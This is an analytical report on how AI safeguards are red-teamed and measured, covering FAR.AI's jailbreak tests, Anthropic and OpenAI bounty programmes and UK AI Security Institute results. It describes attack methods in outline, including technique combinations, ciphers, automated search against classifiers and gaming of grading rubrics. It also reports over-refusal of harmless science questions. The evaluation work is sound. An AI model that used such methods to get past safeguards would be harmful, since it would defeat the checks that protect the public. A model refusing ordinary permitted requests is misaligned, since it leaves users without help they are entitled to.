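Half of FAR.AI's goals are technical requests for information that is harmful whoever asks for it. Timm and colleagues avoided requests that become ordinary once the stated purpose is removed. For example, "how to get a gun to shoot a crowd" becomes "how to get a gun", and answering that is poor evidence of a jailbreak. Two outside experts rated each technical goal and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses many of the same materials and procedures. The other half of the goals are less technical but plainly harmful.

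The choice of questions can greatly change the result. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, only four reports included a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Testers also have to ask the questions without any attack, or they might credit an attack with answers that the model would have given anyway. Timm and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted it as answered if any answer was harmful. By this measure, Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, answered 15 of the 180 technical goals, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

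### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A static test uses attacks that the tester fixes in advance. It is relatively cheap, and the tester can run the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every goal would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, again dropping those that succeeded on fewer than half, and ran the rest on all 72.

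In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate in a static test is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard is strong, although a high rate is still good evidence that it is weak. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching for weaknesses in every live product would have been too expensive at this scale.

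Anthropic's deployed classifiers show a similar difference. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a range of jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses an automated search against the classifier, got past it 92% to 100% of the time, depending on which model the classifier guarded.

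The tester must also report how many tries each attack gets, because an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. However, a novice might not recognise the one good answer.

### Grading answers with a rubric

It isn't enough to check whether the model refused. An answer can sound cooperative and contain nothing useful, or open with a refusal and then give the dangerous procedure anyway. Anthropic's tests therefore use rubric grading, which works in four steps:

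1. A helpful-only model answers each target question without any safeguards.
2. A language model turns the key information in these answers into a checklist, called a rubric.
3. Another model, the grader, counts how many items on the checklist appear in the answer that the attacker obtained.
4. The tester compares this score with the average score of the helpful-only answers.

Suppose a rubric has 12 items and the helpful-only answers contain 8 of them on average. Anthropic's bounty programme required an attacker's answer to score at least half as much as the helpful-only answers, so it would need at least 4 items. An answer with 5 would count as a success, although 5 out of 12 looks poor by itself. If the helpful-only answers contained only 1 item on average, attackers' low scores would be little evidence of good safeguards.

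FAR.AI builds its rubrics from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whichever model it is testing. To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer must contain at least half of the rubric's harmful items. Two more graders must each score it at least 0.75 out of 1, one for how fully it complies and the other for how relevant it is. Using the same rubrics for every model makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how much each model's safeguards hold back, because an unguarded Fable 5, for example, might give much better answers than DeepSeek.

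A rubric also rewards quantity. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, some of the best-scoring reports gained points through very long answers. Others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than answers from an unguarded model.

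### How many answers make a jailbreak universal?

Anthropic and FAR.AI both look for universal jailbreaks but define them differently. In Anthropic's human tests, a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get answers to more than five of Anthropic's eight questions.

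Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of getting a good enough answer to each question, independently of the others, and the graders make no mistakes. The table gives the attack's chance of meeting each definition.

| Definition | Successes required | Chance of qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first programme, universal | 10 of 10 | 11% |
| Anthropic's later programmes, universal | 8 of 8 | 17% |
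| Anthropic's later programmes, high-risk | 6 of 8 | 80% |
| FAR.AI, universal in one domain | 54 of 72 | 88% |

Attacks that FAR.AI would call universal may therefore exist even when a report says nobody found a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's definition better fits the needs of a novice who must complete every step of a project. But with so few questions, one unlucky failure disqualifies a dangerous attack, and a real attacker could try a different technique on the question that failed. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is useful because it includes these near misses.

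The required level of detail also varies, even within one paper. For their automated test, Sharma and colleagues accepted answers that covered 25% of the topics in the helpful-only answers, as long as they included at least two harmful topics.

### When the grader is wrong

Tests that produce thousands of answers use language models to grade them. To check its graders, FAR.AI had members of its red team label 600 answers by hand.

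| Human label | Graders counted a success | Graders counted a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success (246) | 188 | 58 |
| Failure (354) | 8 | 346 |

The graders agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of answers. They counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The 89.0% figure is probably a little high, because the team rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the graders. Before the recheck, agreement was 86%.

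If these error rates applied equally to every attack and goal, the measured success rate would be:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − true rate) × 0.023

An attack that actually works on 90% of goals would score 0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023, or about 69%, and fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%.

The errors are probably not that uniform. Hundreds of attacks met the threshold on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they probably did not all work almost perfectly. The share of successes missed also ranged from 11.4% in hacking to 33.3% in biology. It probably varies between attacks too, since a long, explicit answer is harder to miss than a short or oddly formatted one.

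The 23.6% figure also depends on how FAR.AI chose the 600 answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, it took roughly equal numbers of answers that the graders had counted as successes and as failures. About 28% of the answers counted as failures were really successes. Most answers to a weak attack are counted as failures, so the graders could miss well over 23.6% of its successes. They could miss a much smaller share for a strong attack, because few of its answers are counted as failures.

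When graders miss successful jailbreaks, safeguards look better than they are. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four newest models, but the graders may have missed some. Stronger safeguards are probably the main reason none were found, because all four products blocked most plain biology requests before the model answered. The validation can't establish how many successes the graders miss on Claude or GPT models, because all 246 real successes in the sample came from Gemini and Grok.

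Other graders make very different errors. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested several graders on the same 596 human-labelled answers. Three general-purpose chat models found from 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks, depending on the model. A classifier trained for grading found 97%, but about one in six of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks were not.

A grader that counts failed answers as successes is a bigger problem when an attack gets many tries. Even at FAR.AI's low false positive rate of 2.3%, a grader would have about a 90% chance of counting at least one of 100 failed answers as a success, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice with an attack that generates many answers and keeps the one a grader rates most harmful. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one grader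 had marked as harmful. They then tested four other graders, whose accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and often fell close to chance.

### What zero successes show

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but such an attack may still exist. If a share p of the attacks in the pool were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.003, so with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of the pool is universal.

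Even 0.3% of the pool's more than 100 million combinations would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. An attacker drawing at random would need more than 300 attempts on average to find one, and FAR.AI uses the 0.3% bound to estimate a minimum cost of searching. The 500 expert-built attacks don't lower the bound, because the red-teamer didn't draw them at random.

Grader errors weaken the bound. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes on every goal, even an attack that worked on all 72 goals would meet the threshold only about two-thirds of the time. The bound would then rise from 0.3% to about 0.45%.

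More importantly, the bound applies only to this pool. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks, long conversations that change direction after each answer, or techniques that nobody at FAR.AI has thought of. Drawing a million attacks from the same pool would make the bound much tighter, but it still wouldn't cover these cases.

### Is a jailbroken answer still competent?

An attack can get past every safeguard and still produce a bad answer, because disguising the request may confuse the model. A rubric can miss this by giving credit to an answer that mentions the right chemicals but gets the procedure wrong. FAR.AI's graders don't check accuracy either.

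Testers can measure how much a jailbreak's disguise weakens a model's answers by applying it to harmless exam questions with known answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25% on this multiple-choice test, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

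Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 28 jailbreaks, five science benchmarks and five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The attacks that are hardest to detect don't necessarily reduce a model's ability the most. Some complex ciphers often got past Anthropic's classifier but removed about a third of the model's ability. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it more reliably and reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

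That advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking and reported the best score for each jailbreak, which a real attacker could not do as easily without the answer key. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task that required several steps of action, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. A weapons project may be closer to that task than to an exam, so some loss probably remains even in strong models.

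### The MLCommons benchmark

A public benchmark can fix all of these choices in advance, so that the same test applies to different models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has released one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and first results.

The benchmark has 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from weapons and violent crime to defamation and privacy. The researchers sent each prompt to eight openly available models, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreaks. They used 12 attacks but left one out of the analysis because the grader couldn't handle it. Each attack was a single message.

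The main result is the "resilience gap", the difference in the share of unsafe answers between plain and disguised prompts. That share rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when prompts were disguised, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Violent crime had the largest gap of any category, with unsafe answers rising from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and similar templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that only changed the spelling or encoding stayed below 15%.

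These percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's or FAR.AI's. In most categories, MLCommons counts an answer as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, so an answer that endorses violence counts even if it contains no useful information. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because earlier studies also defined success differently. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal.

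The grader is the benchmark's main weakness. On a set of human-labelled answers to disguised prompts, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It must wrongly flag safe answers far less often on the benchmark's own answers, because otherwise the overall measured rate of unsafe answers would be at least 37.9%, and it was 18.65%. But if the grader wrongly flags safe answers to disguised prompts more often than safe answers to plain ones, part of the measured gap between the two kinds of prompt comes from the grader. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as precise.

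Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain prompts. They may have detected the disguised requests and refused them, or failed to interpret them. The grader may also have misjudged some of the answers. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

So far MLCommons has tested only models that anyone can download, and no product with a built-in classifier. The method only requires sending prompts and reading answers, so it would also work on such a product. MLCommons left company-run models out of the first version partly because their terms of service may prohibit such tests, and partly because the companies might keep the test prompts.

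### Measuring false positives from outside

A product that refuses everything would pass every test described so far, so a complete test also needs harmless requests. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology refusals, an earlier comparison of 32 models found that models that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark, pairs each attack with a harmless counterpart and scores the responses to both.

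An outsider can build a similar test by pairing each harmful question with a closely matched harmless one, as in HaloGuard's training data, and adding everyday questions. Some of the harmless questions should use the same disguises as the attacks. The tester then counts how often the product refuses, stops partway through an answer or switches to a weaker model. Sending each question several times helps, because Timm and colleagues found that a product may block a request on one try and let it through on the next.

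The test also needs some requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology research prompts, included 15 such requests. They show whether a model that refuses few research prompts is using good judgement or rarely refuses anything.

In *SciHazard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless science questions but only 54.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 refused 26.0% of the harmless ones. Both models would probably refuse a much smaller share of scientists' everyday questions.

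They also include the model's own refusals. The form of the response sometimes helps to distinguish these from classifier blocks. In *RefusalBench*'s set of requests that models should refuse, every refusal from an Anthropic model was a content-filter notice rather than text written by the model, which suggests that a separate safeguard blocked the requests.

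## What have the developers' own red-teaming programmes found?

Anthropic has published the results of six rounds of human attacks on its safeguard classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first round, one team found one in the second, and attackers found at least five more in the remaining four rounds. OpenAI also pays people to attack its safeguards but has published less about the outcomes. Google's AI bounty programme excludes jailbreaks.

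### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Anthropic ran its first programme for two months on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find security flaws. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers.

Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers considered these questions safe to share. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the system to answer, and told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, and try again, though a real attacker would not get this feedback.

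None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Because this participant got detailed answers to six of ten questions, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting one at each step of a weapons project. They estimated, as an illustration, that over many steps the safeguards could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. But an attacker's success rate would depend on which answers they needed, and would be far above 60% for those six questions and far below it for the other four.

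The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It counted the time slots in which each participant used the system, then adjusted the total using hours that participants reported in a survey. People may overstate their hours, so the estimate could be too high. Anthropic's cautious headline figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from the bottom of the range.

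Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. That is low pay for skilled security work, and most participants must have earned nothing. The results are therefore better evidence of what interested people will try for a modest chance of a prize than of what a well-funded group that badly wants the answers would do.

The prototype also benefited from refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate no commercial product could sustain, because a system that refuses that much will stop many attacks too.

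The best reports mostly exploited the grading, which Sharma and colleagues see as attackers targeting the weakest part of a system. They also note that none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models while leaving the request openly harmful. This counts in the classifiers' favour, but people spent some of the 4,720 hours trying to beat the scoring rather than the classifiers, so the total overstates how hard they tested the classifiers.

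The one report that seemed to answer everything did so because of the software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after a flag, and the results exclude it. Excluding it is fair for measuring the classifiers but would be a mistake in judging the product, since the user still receives the dangerous text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list the same lesson from their own development and red-teaming, and recommend testing the product end to end.

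### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight questions, which participants had to pass in order. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 had passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out people who passed none.

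Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's attack was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their attacks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

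The strict count of one is the right measure of whether a single technique would work on further questions, but the system failed four times if the goal was only to get these eight answers.

At first Anthropic offered no money. On February 5 it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and it eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. All the successes came after that announcement. The prizes may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded people to keep going, but passing eight levels also takes time, so the successes could have come late even without prizes.

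The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and retrained them once it saw how an attack worked.

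The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. These errors probably did not change the result, because most people affected submitted again and staff regraded the work of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

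Only the demonstration's classifiers fell to a universal jailbreak, but the numbers are too small to show that they were weaker than the prototype's. If both systems were equally hard to break and the two rounds together produced one universal jailbreak, it would turn up in the demonstration about 44% of the time, based on the hours spent in each round.

### Four later systems

Anthropic then ran bounty programmes on four successive designs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions. The last column of this table adds exact 95% intervals, calculated from the published counts, assuming the discoveries were independent.

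| System | Model it guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

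The paper describes the last system, which went into production, as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but the ranking depends on very few discoveries. The exchange classifier would have ranked first, at 4.4 per million, with one fewer discovery against it, and the production system would have ranked third with one more.

Even the first and last intervals overlap. That does not prove the two rates are the same, so it is better to compare them directly. If the production system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 queries should have turned up three or four vulnerabilities, but they turned up one. Allowing for the uncertainty in both counts, if the two systems were equally weak, a gap at least this large in the production system's favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

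The evidence for the three newer designs as a group is stronger. All three are exchange classifiers, which judge the answer together with the request. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old design's rate. If the old design were no worse, a result this bad for it would occur a little under 5% of the time. The data therefore give fair support to the move to exchange classifiers, but little to the ranking of the three newer systems.

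Anthropic could have reached a firmer conclusion by testing for longer. If the production system had received as many queries as the oldest one, and attackers had kept finding weaknesses at the same rate, they would have found three or four, compared with 13 in the oldest system. A gap like that would occur by chance only about 1% or 2% of the time.

Queries also vary in how much effort they take. Attackers sent the production system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many must have been quick variations or generated by scripts. If people in another round thought longer before each query, the classifier would look worse per query even if it were just as good. And one skilled person may find several related weaknesses, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the intervals indicate.

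#### Changes between rounds

The rounds also differed systematically, since the systems tested guarded three different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not think this matters much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. This probably made the attackers more effective. Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid 5% extra for each additional answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail. The extra payment addressed a complaint about the first programme, in which attackers had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half that detail.

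Anthropic's new pay scale offered less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, even though attacks that answer six or seven out of eight still count as high-risk vulnerabilities. Participants may have stopped reporting such attacks, or stopped looking for them, which would lower the rate without any improvement in the classifiers. The larger reward for complete success would raise it. The totals don't show which effect was bigger.

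#### Universal jailbreaks of the four systems

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got it to answer every question at half detail. The people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours to find. The production system had none, and its single vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

These times cover only the people who succeeded. All the attackers of the production system together spent about 1,736 hours to find one vulnerability, and an attacker can't know in advance whether he will succeed in 30 hours or, like many others, find nothing. Thirty hours is roughly a lower bound on the time a talented attacker needs, and 1,736 hours is closer to what an average one needs.

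Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also report that the production system had the best "minimum discovery time", the time taken by the fastest find. That measure favours systems with fewer finds, because the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find.

For the cascade, the paper's main text reports that no single attack got it to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This standard is stricter than the one used for the others, which required only half the detail, so it is unclear whether any of the five attacks would have counted as universal by the usual rule. A footnote says that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

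That footnote is the paper's best evidence of how much a bounty can miss. Participants sent 569,000 queries to the cascade, for rewards of up to $35,000, and the result looked almost identical to the exchange classifier's. Yet people with more skill and better tools fully bypassed the cascade. The production system's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, with about a third as many queries, so it is weak evidence that experts would have failed there too.

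### Programmes and results in 2026

OpenAI began with the product then called ChatGPT agent, for which *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) requested one universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got them all answered, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

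By April 2026 the target was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's desktop coding app, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required only five answers. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, this change raises its chance of working on all of them from 11% to 33%. Both programmes also required the attacker to start from a clean chat and avoid triggering moderation. This is stricter than a real attack, where a few flags may not matter.

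In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier reward. It may have raised the amount because nobody had won and a harder problem needs better pay, or because somebody had and it wanted to find the next weakness sooner.

#### GPT-6 Astra

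OpenAI has published more about the tests it ran before launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to an improvement in the model's own refusals, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that new training techniques made Astra more resistant. OpenAI reports only that its second-stage misuse monitor, which checks content flagged by the first stage, performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. Most of the progress published this autumn is therefore in the model itself rather than in the classifiers around it.

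The system card also covers attacks on the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI's staff first retried old jailbreaks. Neither the previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. However, automated searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and is still testing them.

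One measured part of this work used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, a type of AI chip. That figure covers the model under attack but not the models attacking it.

The four private firms that OpenAI hired found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the product to do something the policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated it partly by how much of its ability the model kept. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's own red-teamers could see the model's private reasoning, but OpenAI does not say that the firms could.

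The firms' count of zero does not show that Astra had no serious weaknesses, because OpenAI's own searches found some in the same safeguards. The difference may come from access or computing power, or from the criteria, since OpenAI does not say whether its own finds would have met the standard it set the firms.

#### Google and Anthropic

Google pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products. But it does not pay for jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through the product's feedback function, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google assesses weapons and hacking risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the framework to one model, but there is no bounty result for Gemini to compare with Anthropic's.

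In July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a five-level severity scale from "none" to "critical". For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same here as on the scale, the statement covers only the top level and would still be true if there were jailbreaks rated "high".

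Fable 5.1 also has a wider safety margin, which Anthropic chose because the model is better at hacking. Its classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they intervene more often than those on Opus 5. Any resistance Fable 5.1 shows may therefore come partly from blocking more borderline requests rather than from recognising attacks better.

### When the developer sets the rules

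A developer that runs its own test chooses the questions, the pay, the grading standard and what to publish, and each choice can make the product look better without anyone being dishonest. Readers will find the choice of what to publish the hardest to correct for. A footnote in the research paper reports the universal jailbreaks that experts found in the cascade, but Anthropic omits them from its public summary, which reports for the production system that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". Both documents are accurate, but someone who read only the summary would think better of these designs than someone who read the footnote.

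Developers are more convincing when they report weaknesses in their own safeguards than when they report successes. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent 13 serious vulnerabilities, four of them universal, in a system that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. But it published them alongside the design that replaced that system, when they made the replacement look good. OpenAI likewise put countermeasures in place before it reported the new jailbreaks it had found. A company has much less reason to publish a weakness it cannot yet fix, and some good reasons not to.

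Developers still have advantages over outside testers. They record every attempt, including the failures, so they can calculate a rate of discovery. Outsiders usually learn about other people's successful attacks but almost never about their failures. Developers also have an unguarded model to grade answers against, and they can find out why an attack worked. When a participant seemed to have beaten the 2024 prototype, only someone with access to the system could have traced the result to the 128-token fault.

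The same access helps developers assess public claims of jailbreaks. After a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers, which may have come from the fallback model. Anthropic judged that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, and its review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Outsiders could not have done that review and cannot check it.

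The recorded attacks are useful long after a programme ends. Anthropic has replayed them against new classifiers, including its probe. A developer can also fix a weakness and retest it within days.

Anthropic could make its rounds much easier to compare without helping attackers. Four of the eight questions stayed the same when it revised the programme, so it could publish each system's results on those four, at half detail, next to the totals. It could also set the pay scale and the number of queries before a round begins, and commit to publishing the result whatever it is.

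## What have government institutes and independent groups found?

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on the leading models of four companies in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. Both groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's experts broke the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it.

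### The UK institute's tests

The institute's red-teamers work with developers and pose as attackers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The jailbreaks in the 2025 report produced prohibited information almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

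The report measures robustness by how long an expert needs to find such a jailbreak. It doesn't name the models.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | more than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biology | 30 minutes | about ten times as long |
| One model, two subjects | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
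| Downloadable model and well-defended company-run model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold rise in the effort needed for an attack, which is the report's main evidence of progress. The quick attack used a publicly known weakness and got answers to 98% of the harmful requests. The slow one required a new, complex method and got answers to 89%.

The comparison probably overstates how much stronger the second model was. The ten minutes leave out the time someone else had already spent finding the public weakness. Similarly, anyone who obtained the new attack could use it on the second model in minutes until the developer blocked it. The 40-fold figure also comes from a single pair of models, so it is weak evidence of a general rate of improvement, though it is good evidence that the easiest attacks had stopped working on some products.

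The other rows show that progress was uneven. A developer may build a monitoring model for biology and rely on the guarded model's own refusals for other subjects. If the model is downloadable, an attacker can switch the monitoring off.

The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. It tested models from six companies with attacks from a public competition, and a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A capable model can even be easier to attack if it can decode text that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

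In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Repeated tests of GPT-5.6

The institute's most informative safeguard result of 2026 appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9. In each round of testing, the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again.

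The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks that exploit them. They also did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks found, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

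These testers had much more information than a customer does. While testing, they could see the exact policy wording, the classifiers' verdicts, and the reasoning of the model that makes the second-stage check. An ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer.

The repeated success is still serious evidence against the safeguards, because each round began after OpenAI had responded to the previous one. If the first jailbreaks had depended on a few isolated mistakes, later rounds should have been much harder. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long each took, so its account doesn't show whether they were.

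Cybersecurity may have been vulnerable partly because OpenAI's monitoring system catches high-risk conversations less reliably there than in biology. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations, it caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap fits the institute's earlier finding that biology is usually the best-defended subject.

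### FAR.AI's comparison of companies

Timm and colleagues tested seven models through paid public APIs. They began in the week of June 29, 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Two weeks later they tested three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5.

The 360 harmful goals cover five domains, and an attack is universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of that domain's goals. The table gives the results for each company's newest model in the test. An attack that was universal in several domains counts once.

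| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance. If the 1,000 random attacks are a fair sample of the pool, the 95% interval for Grok 4.5 is about 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000, compared with 11 to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The graders missed many real successes, so the true counts are probably higher.

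An expert-built attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds of attack drew on the same techniques, and the expert-built ones were not tailored to any model. The experts did better mainly by leaving out techniques that rarely help.

The expert attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Developers can therefore use random testing, which takes little effort, to find where an expert would probably succeed.

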